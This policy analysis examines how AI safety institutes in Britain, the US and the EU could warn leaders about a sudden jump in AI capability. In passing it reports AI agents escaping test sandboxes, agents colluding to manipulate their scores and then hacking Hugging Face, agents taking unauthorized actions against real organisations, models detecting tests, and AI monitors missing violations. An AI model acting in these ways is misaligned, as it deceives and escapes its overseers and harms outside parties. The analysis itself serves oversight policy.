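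Narayan also works for two departments. Chi Onwurah addressed her September letter to him, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, sees this split as a mistake. Her *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* argues that the old department could consider AI as a whole and that "confusion will reign" unless Burnham makes responsibilities clearer. She was more concerned with public services than with warnings, but the split could hinder a warning too. The business department exists to help firms grow, and its officials might want a say in any message that could frighten investors.

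The institute could bypass the minister by warning the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as the Taskforce's chair. Ollie Ilott is the official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott used to run the institute and would need little explanation of a test result. Jade Leung, who is both the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, could deliver the finding in person.

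But the Taskforce's job is to drive the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. Its staff would have to fit an alarming result into that strategy, and could easily make it sound less urgent in the process. A note that began "this model may be able to improve itself" might reach Burnham as one risk among several in a paper on productivity.

The prime minister's adviser on AI is supposed to help the Taskforce and could also take the finding straight to Burnham. Leung held that post full time until the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor only "in due course". While the post is empty, a warning cannot go to its most obvious recipient.

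On November 30 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee that he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could turn a warning into orders for every department within a day. But it will discuss only what somebody puts on its agenda, and the announcement doesn't give the institute a seat or the right to call a meeting.

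The directors can skip all of these steps, as they did when they wrote to Burnham in November. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the directors' letter. A prime minister can therefore hear about a jump from the companies as early as he hears from the institute, and the companies have a large commercial interest in how he reacts.

### The cyber center and the security services

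The institute's closest partner among the security bodies is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, so a finding about hacking has a second route to senior ministers. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ's director must report every year to the prime minister and a secretary of state, in practice the foreign secretary, and may report to either at any time. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has a similar power under an earlier law.

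Unlike the institute's directors, GCHQ's director has a legal power to warn the prime minister. If the institute shared an alarming hacking result with the cyber center, GCHQ could take it to Burnham even if Narayan's officials were still editing the paper. The institute's testers and the national security adviser's staff are also now in the same department, the Cabinet Office.

The route suits some findings better than others. GCHQ would see at once why a new hacking ability mattered, and MI5 would probably react just as fast to one that helped terrorists make a weapon. A model's skill at AI research is not itself an attack, so each service could reasonably consider it someone else's responsibility. Secrecy can also slow the response, because fewer people are allowed to read a classified finding, and the experts best able to judge whether it is real may not have clearance.

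### Washington's formal line

The US center formally reports through NIST to the commerce secretary and then to the president. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the center's acting director since July, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

The center has had trouble keeping a leader all year. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told reporters that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but still hadn't done so in November.

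Because Raman leads both NIST and the center, a warning has one fewer person to pass through, but nobody's main task is to run the center and argue for it. The arrangement also makes part of H.R. 9363 rather pointless for now, since the bill would let the center's director bypass NIST, and Raman holds both posts.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would be the official most likely not to pass a warning on. He also has tariffs and export controls to deal with, and he has accused others of using national security as a cover for regulation. He might want a lot of proof before telling Trump that an American company's new model was dangerous.

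Since November 2024, a warning has also been able to reach the president indirectly, through the NSA. That month the center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, which it chaired, to pool expertise and test models jointly. The first members came from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA. NSA staff are subject to the CRITIC directive, so if a center official described the Thursday finding to an NSA colleague on the taskforce, and the colleague judged it grave enough, the NSA would have to alert the president. However, the directive doesn't require the center's official to mention the finding.

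### Washington's informal line

In April, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the center with him: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

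On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. They said the conversations were ongoing, so the arrangement may since have become more formal.

An informal line can be very fast. Kratsios might hear about the Thursday finding by Friday lunchtime, while Raman was still waiting for the repeat test. But informal arrangements rarely settle who has to pass a message on. Kratsios and Lutnick could each assume that the other had told the president. A White House official could also ask the staff to hold a result back until after a summit or a company's product launch, without leaving a record.

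Publication would normally offer some protection against this, because outsiders can read a published finding that officials have ignored. But the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and in November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. If officials in Washington ignored the Thursday finding now, outsiders might not learn of it.

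### The intelligence director's task force

Trump added another possible recipient on October 4, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

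The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The clock started when it adopted its charter, after its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and biosecurity, each with related dangers, and "model control and accountability". A model that could improve itself would best fit in the third area.

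A report due in February can't give timely warning of a finding made in December. The task force may also not be looking very hard for bad news. Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead, and the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests a second aim that a frightening test result would complicate.

Clayton himself could be much more useful than his task force. His office oversees the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president, so a finding he took seriously could reach Trump the next day. He and Lutnick could also create a real duty to warn by jointly bringing the center into the intelligence community, which would put it under the CRITIC directive. Neither appears to have proposed this. The drawback is that intelligence bodies work in secret, and the center already publishes too little.

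### Brussels and the 27 capitals

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). A tester at the Office would tell the head of the evaluation unit, who would tell the Office's director. Above the director are the director-general, who runs DG CNECT, and then the executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, who took up the post in December 2024. A warning would therefore go through four people before reaching the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, not counting the private offices that filter what commissioners read.

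Each official who passes a warning up through the AI Office in Brussels has reason to soften its wording. The Office is a regulator, so a finding about a model may become evidence against the company that made it, and the company's lawyers may one day read the memo describing it. A British tester can email a director that "this is terrifying" without much legal risk. An official in Brussels would probably write that the model "may present certain characteristics meriting further assessment", and by the time the warning reached a fourth official, it could be hard to tell that anything urgent had happened.

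The directorate also promotes AI in Europe. When the Commission organized the Office in 2024, it created a unit for AI safety alongside units for innovation and robotics. The director therefore has to tell von der Leyen about both the successes of European AI and its dangers.

National governments would need the warning as well as von der Leyen, because they control Europe's armies, police and hospitals. They usually get their information through the AI Board. Under Article 65 of the AI Act, a national representative chairs the Board, while the Office attends without a vote, prepares the agenda and calls meetings when the chair asks. The Office could phone the chair on Friday and propose an emergency meeting. But the representatives are mostly officials, and each would have to pass the news up through their own government, so one prime minister might hear on Friday night and another the following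 Wednesday.

Member states do have a faster system for emergencies, the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which brings governments and EU bodies together at short notice. The country that holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, can activate it. The Council used it for Covid-19 and for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of December. Someone in the Commission would still have to alert the Irish government, and the AI Act doesn't assign that task to anyone.

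### Closeness against independence

The best argument for putting testers near the leader is that only a head of government can order every ministry to act at once. The best evidence for it is Burnham's response in November. The day after the date on the institute's letter, he announced the new committee and said that his conversations with the institute and the companies had persuaded him that a "tipping point" might be near. He also asked the country's most senior civil servant to commission a rapid review of all departments' cyber defenses, after an attack on the work and pensions department, apparently using AI tools. The old science department probably could not have done that much in a day. But this is a single case, and the prime minister wanted to listen.

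Supporters of the American move make a similar case. They told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Under the Commerce Department, the center has a small budget and no permanent director, which supports their argument.

Advocates of independence argue that leaders can silence the people who work close to them. Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials will alter or tone down the center's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who serve the public. The critics' strongest evidence is the firing in April, because a director who can lose the job within days has good reason to hesitate before sending the president bad news.

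The plan to move the center's officials probably didn't cause the halt in publication, because Congress was already asking about the halt in August, two months before news of the plan came out. But the halt may have followed Lutnick's April invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the administration hasn't given a reason for it that would rule out their involvement.

Britain has a milder version of the problem. The public could read the directors' letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, but a prime minister who found it embarrassing could have withheld it. Going to Parliament isn't a reliable way to bypass the prime minister, because institute staff are civil servants, who by long-standing convention give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers. When the institute appeared before MPs in October, it sat beside senior government officials, according to the Business,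 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Ministers can also give MPs old information. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September about that summer's incidents with AI agents, but for the growth in hacking ability he cited test results that the institute had published in May.

The reorganization also made it less clear which MPs should oversee the institute. The committee that questioned it in October scrutinizes the business department, but the institute is in the Cabinet Office. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, including model access and incident reporting, but none of the headings concerns what the institute must tell ministers.

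People close to a leader can also have ties to the AI industry. In her September letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. As a former adviser, Clifford wouldn't handle a warning, but the next adviser might, and that person could reasonably expect job offers from the companies whose models the institute tests.

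For warnings about a capability jump, closeness to the leader is probably worth more than independence. The institutes in London and Washington have no power over companies, so if they can't reach the leader quickly, they can only publish their findings and hope someone acts. Distance doesn't guarantee independence either. The AI Office is four reporting steps from von der Leyen, yet it belongs to an organization that wants more AI in Europe. Critics mostly worry that directors can't safely speak up and that outsiders can't see the findings. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish would address much of that concern without moving the testers further from the leader.

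## What the institutes can see before a model is released

An institute can't warn about a model it hasn't seen, even if its director can speak directly to the head of government. The UK institute and the US center see new models early because developers choose to share them, sometimes only days before release. Some American laws require companies to report dangers, but so far those reports go to state offices.

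### What the testing agreements give

The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their frontier models before deployment, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. The US center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing", a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

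Meta and the Chinese developers are missing from both lists. If DeepSeek trained a model far ahead of its rivals, both institutes would probably learn of it when the public did, unless an intelligence agency had found out first.

Testers get more access than ordinary customers do. Developers frequently give the US center versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and officials from other agencies can take part. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

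This access can be very useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before the release. But testers can look for weaknesses in safeguards quickly, because one successful attempt proves that a weakness exists. They need many runs of many tasks to show that a model is far better than its predecessors at long, difficult work, and the agreements may not give them enough time. NIST gave no minimum number of days in its announcement. The UK institute's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 may or may not be typical.

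### Access as a favor

In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the UK institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 AI summit, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

Naming those companies would be harder now. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 before its release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested. The government may have decent commercial reasons for this, but Parliament can't tell which companies' models the institute is unable to examine.

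Narayan defended the voluntary system again in August, after AI agents broke out of their test environments, though he didn't rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). A Commons committee has since called for legal powers of access.

The UK institute's access to American models also depends on the US government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and did not restore public access to Fable 5 until June 30, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The UK institute's staff are mostly foreign persons under American law, so Anthropic presumably needed a license to give them access too.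 Another such order could cut them off from the model they most need to test.

### What testers may pass on

The US center's agreements seem to give it wide latitude to brief the government. NIST lists information-sharing and "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the agreements' purposes, and experts from several agencies regularly give feedback on the tests.

An early warning from either institute will nearly always be private, because an institute that published before the company did would reveal an unreleased product, and the company could decline to share the next one. The UK institute did publish a warning about Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic's decision that the model was too dangerous to release, but Anthropic had already told the public about it.

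### The American framework and its 30 days

In his June 2026 order, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director judges to have advanced hacking abilities. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access is meant to help them protect critical infrastructure.

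The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the government may have more than 30 days with it before public release. But because the period is "up to" 30 days, a company that offered three would still be within the terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

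For a capability jump, what the tests cover may matter more than how long they last. The order covers hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but only fairly good at hacking might never qualify. Its developer could then release it without offering the government any time to test it under the framework.

The government has no legal right to this access. As Just Security points out, the order invokes no existing statute that could support a compulsory scheme, and Trump expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice, though, companies have good reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because the administration used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but the timing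 supports its argument, since OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

That pressure works best on a company whose launch could be delayed. It gives a developer much less reason to show the government a model it plans to use only internally.

### Why the text is still secret

The White House said it had finished the framework by August 1. Two days later it still would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The AI Now Institute says only participating companies would learn the details, and it lists Meta and Nvidia among them along with the main developers.

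Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that these revealed the framework "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, which the government refused in full on October 30, withholding 30 records totaling 60 pages.

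One of the 30 is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's letter on a little-known news site, gives three grounds for withholding it:

- national security, because disclosure could cause "grave damage"
- a 2015 law that protects shared information about cyber threats
- privilege, which covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice

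The first ground is reasonable for some of the contents. If the document describes the hacking threshold, a developer who read it could train a model to score just below it. It's harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing whether the government gets 10 days or 30. The claim of privilege also looks odd for a finished text that the government has shown to several companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this by early November.

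Because the seven pages are secret, the public can't tell whether they require the NSA to tell the president about an alarming result within a day, or whether they mention the president at all. The public also can't tell whether the terms stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the unsettled points. If the terms do prevent sharing, the UK institute could lose much of its access to models before release.

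### What companies have to report

California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers report dangers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Roll Call. The table compares the California and New York laws with two federal proposals, the Great American AI Act draft and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on June 25.

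| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A catastrophe, injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer and so makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety incident, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
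| Great American AI Act draft | Failed safeguards, loss of control, or unauthorized access to weights | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | The US center; the police if danger is imminent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | The commerce secretary |

The California and New York laws don't list the US center as a recipient of companies' reports. Suppose a company in San Francisco discovers that its newest model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The company must report this within 15 days to a state office that mostly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. That office may pass the report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The US center's staff are the people best able to judge the report, but they could hear about it months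 later or never.

The Great American AI Act draft would fix most of that by sending incident reports to the center's director, with copies for any state attorney general who asked for them. But the 15-day rule applies "except as provided" in the rule for imminent danger, which requires the company to report to a law enforcement agency. Read literally, the center would receive reports of ordinary incidents but might not receive reports of the worst ones. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by requiring both reports.

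Moran's bill is the only one of the four that would require reporting a capability even if nothing had gone wrong. The other three require a report only after something goes wrong, and the EU's incident reports have the same weakness. A company whose model suddenly became much better at designing viruses would have nothing to report under SB 53 if the model was secure and followed instructions.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This is a real duty to warn, because it has a trigger, an obligation, named recipients and a deadline, although the president isn't among the recipients. It might not cover capability jumps, because a new ability that nobody has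 misused may not count as an "incident". The department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers, who may prefer high ones.

Britain has nothing similar. After an OpenAI agent hacked the Hugging Face platform, the UK Parliament published a letter asking the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate.

### Models that stay inside the company

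A capability jump will nearly always appear first in a model that only the developer's staff can use. Most of the arrangements above are poor at catching it at that stage, because they are timed around a release or apply only after an accident.

The 30-day period in Trump's order is counted back from the day a company gives the model to trusted partners, so it never starts if the company doesn't share the model with them. The Great American AI Act draft has the same problem. A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk before "deploying" a new frontier model, but the U.S. House of Representatives text defines deploying as making a model available to a third party. A company could therefore run a far more capable model in its own laboratories for a year without publishing those assessments.

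Other parts of the draft do cover internal use. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and how they manage the risk that it gets around their oversight. The US center would also open a confidential channel for reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, though the clause creating the channel sets no deadline for submitting them.

California goes further. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This rule is useful, and probably the nearest thing any American government has to a legal right to know about internal models. But the summaries go to the state, not to a national AI safety institute, and they can arrive late. On the three-month schedule, if a model's capabilities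 jumped the day after one summary, the next would be due about 90 days later.

Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the argument that a model is not yet the public's problem if nobody outside the company, such as a terrorist, can ask it for help. During testing, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three organizations' systems. An internal model can also speed up the company's own research, which would bring forward the next jump in capability while officials were still waiting to hear about the current one.

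Companies sometimes share unreleased models with the US center for testing. OpenAI has proposed making the center the government's main body for measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The center could hardly do that well without seeing companies' internal models. The proposal would also override state laws, which would be a substantial benefit to OpenAI.

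### How many days of warning for GPT-5.6

The release of GPT-5.6 illustrates these differences. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, 2026, but the government asked it not to, and it released the model to a small group of trusted partners that day instead. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Suppose an institute's staff had needed five days to find and check something alarming in the model. The table shows how much warning they could have given, depending on how long they had access before June 26.

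| Length of access | Staff get the model | Staff can warn | Days left before the preview | Days left before July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 19 | June 24 | 2 | 14 |
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | June 12 | June 17 | 9 | 21 |
| 30 days, the maximum in Trump's order | May 27 | June 1 | 25 | 37 |
| 90 days, the maximum in the May draft | March 28 | April 2 | 85 | 97 |

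Only the first two rows were possible for this model, because Trump didn't sign the order until June 2 and the framework is dated July 31. The last row is also optimistic because a model 90 days from release may still be in training, and tests of an unfinished model could easily miss what the final one can do.

With a week's access and the open launch OpenAI had planned, a minister would have had two days. The other 12 days before July 8, which no rule required, came from a request the government made for this one model.

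These dates also start too late, because OpenAI's researchers must have had the model before anyone else. If they began using it on April 27, 60 days before the preview, a jump would have existed inside the company for 58 days before an institute with a week's access could report it. With the full 30 days of access, the delay would still have been 35 days. It could have been shorter only if OpenAI had offered the model sooner, or if a law had required the company to disclose the jump in April.

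## What the institutes have told ministers so far

The UK institute has no known duty to warn its government about a capability jump, but it has done so. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed a four-page letter dated November 29, 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The letter was mainly about the prospect of recursive self-improvement with no people involved.

### What the directors told Burnham

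The directors wrote in their letter that AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. As a result, self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), relays the figures behind this claim. At the start of the year, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half a day of work by AI agents for every day of their own. By November, that had risen to almost six days, and the agents finished without human help nearly half of the research tasks that took several hours. At Anthropic, AI models led 26 percent of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent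 testing organization, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Most of these figures come from the companies, and it isn't obvious what it means for a model to "lead" research. Six days of agent work may also be worth much less than six days of a good researcher's time. METR's estimate is the most important one for ministers because it concerns the speed of progress. If it's right, they have about half as much time as before to prepare for any given advance. Agent work at OpenAI grew roughly twelvefold, so if the growth was steady, it doubled about every three months.

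### How sure they were

Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to MPs, The Straits Times reported. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if nothing changed. The statement included no probability or date, so Burnham couldn't tell from it alone whether the directors meant a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance, or whether he had six months or five years.

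They may have been unable to do better, and an invented number would have been worse. But a prime minister who wanted to do nothing could have quoted their sentence as an excuse. It probably wouldn't have met a strict legal trigger, such as a belief that a particular model will defeat a safeguard within six months. So the directors' freedom to write when they liked had one advantage over a narrow duty, because it let them report a serious but still vague worry.

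They were blunter about safety techniques, writing that current ones have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They could draw on the institute's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. According to ai-monitor, the model recognized that it was being tested in 85 percent of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested might behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

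Using AI to monitor other AI also had problems. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behavior, it missed 19 percent of the known violations. Surprisingly, it missed 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. People can't easily catch what AI monitors miss. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor has flagged about 100,000 records of such work, and people have looked at roughly 50 of them.

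The directors also told Burnham that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester gets access. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, an opposition leader asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The directors may therefore have been warning partly about models that their staff had never tested.

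### Publication and the government's response

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it was online by the afternoon of Monday, November 30. The Prime Minister's Office had published his response ten minutes earlier. That afternoon he also answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees.

The letter was timed so neatly that Burnham's staff and the institute probably planned it around the hearing. He also mentioned conversations with the institute "over recent days", so he may well have heard the warning before he saw it in writing. The letter is therefore good evidence that the institute will answer frankly when a prime minister asks for its view, but weaker evidence that its directors would warn one who hadn't asked.

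Besides the new Cabinet committee, Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants countries to agree on four things:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
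- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. Some other measures in the announcement, such as the review of cyber defenses after the attack on the pensions department, had little to do with the letter. The government had already put £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and defending against cyberattacks.

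The response was quick, but it mostly gives officials and foreign governments more places to discuss the problem. None of the measures requires a company to slow down or show the institute an internal model, or requires the directors to write again if things get worse. The compact is planned for a summit in November 2027. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world couldn't wait that long, and he was right to worry, because agent work at OpenAI would grow sixteenfold by the summit if it kept doubling every three months.

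### The September statement and the institute's own incident

On September 7, twelve weeks before the letter, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if AI capabilities were to "advance faster than the techniques to secure, control, or reliably direct them". The directors later forecast much the same danger, though with great uncertainty.

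Narayan mainly discussed a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone well beyond what their operators intended. One agent had used an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others had reached real computer systems, or tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code. He told Parliament that all of this had happened in testing or development, and that existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented it. But he also noted that the affected organizations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards, which makes his claim about prevention less reassuring.

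The November letter gave a harsher account of one of these cases. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their scores. Around 700 of them then attacked the Hugging Face platform. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Narayan had mentioned "hundreds of agents over several days" without linking them to a company.

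One incident happened at the institute itself. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do at their worst. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

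The institute published this account on August 4, a week after the discovery, though no known rule required it to. That is probably the best sign so far that its leaders will report bad news, since this account embarrassed them. The minister's statement to Parliament came five weeks later, possibly because MPs don't normally sit in August.

### Hacking trends and the 2025 report

The institute's findings on hacking reached ministers early and led to a public warning. Narayan told Parliament in September that, according to the institute's May results, the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year, compared with less than threefold under the institute's older estimate of eight months per doubling.

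Ministers had been using a similar figure since the spring. On April 15, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told company leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new AI models could do work "that previously required rare expertise". They cited institute tests showing hacking abilities doubling every four months, as Quinn reported. The institute published its May results about a month later, so the two ministers had probably been briefed privately. This is roughly how a warning ought to work, although the difference between four months and five is larger than it looks. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every five months means about fivefold growth.

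The first public signal, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, was less of a warning. It drew on two years of testing, including tests of whether models could do simplified AI research and copy themselves to other computers. Staff were therefore already measuring the ability about which the directors wrote to Burnham a year later.

In the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials stressed that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made". They added, though a reader could easily have missed it, that the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Both statements can be true, but a minister who read only the first would have felt much safer than the institute's results justified.

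### Whether the letter came early or late

The letter was early as a warning that AI might improve itself with no people involved, since people still led about three-quarters of the research and development at Anthropic. But it was late to warn that AI was speeding up AI research, because the pace of progress had already doubled by METR's estimate.

Others had said as much in public. By late August, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On September 9 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction, and within days the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*).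 So a Londoner who followed the news would have known the gist of the directors' letter more than two months before Burnham received it. The directors added their own test results, and they work for a body that doesn't sell AI.

The institute could have written sooner. If agent work at OpenAI grew steadily, it had more than tripled by mid-June, from half a day to about 1.7 days of agent work for each day a researcher worked. That would have been a good reason to alert a minister, although the institute may not have had the figures yet, and Burnham only took office in July.

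Private warnings could have come much earlier than the public ones. Kyle was already writing about rising capabilities in February 2025, and Kendall and Jarvis evidently heard about the hacking trend quickly. Based on the public record, though, the letter looks at least two or three months late.

A duty to warn would not necessarily have fixed this, because a director can report only what the staff foresee. On December 1, two days after the date on the letter, the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in in five hours. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five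 hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

### The US action against two Anthropic models

The US government took much stronger action on June 12, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is unclear whether a warning from the US center contributed to the government's action.

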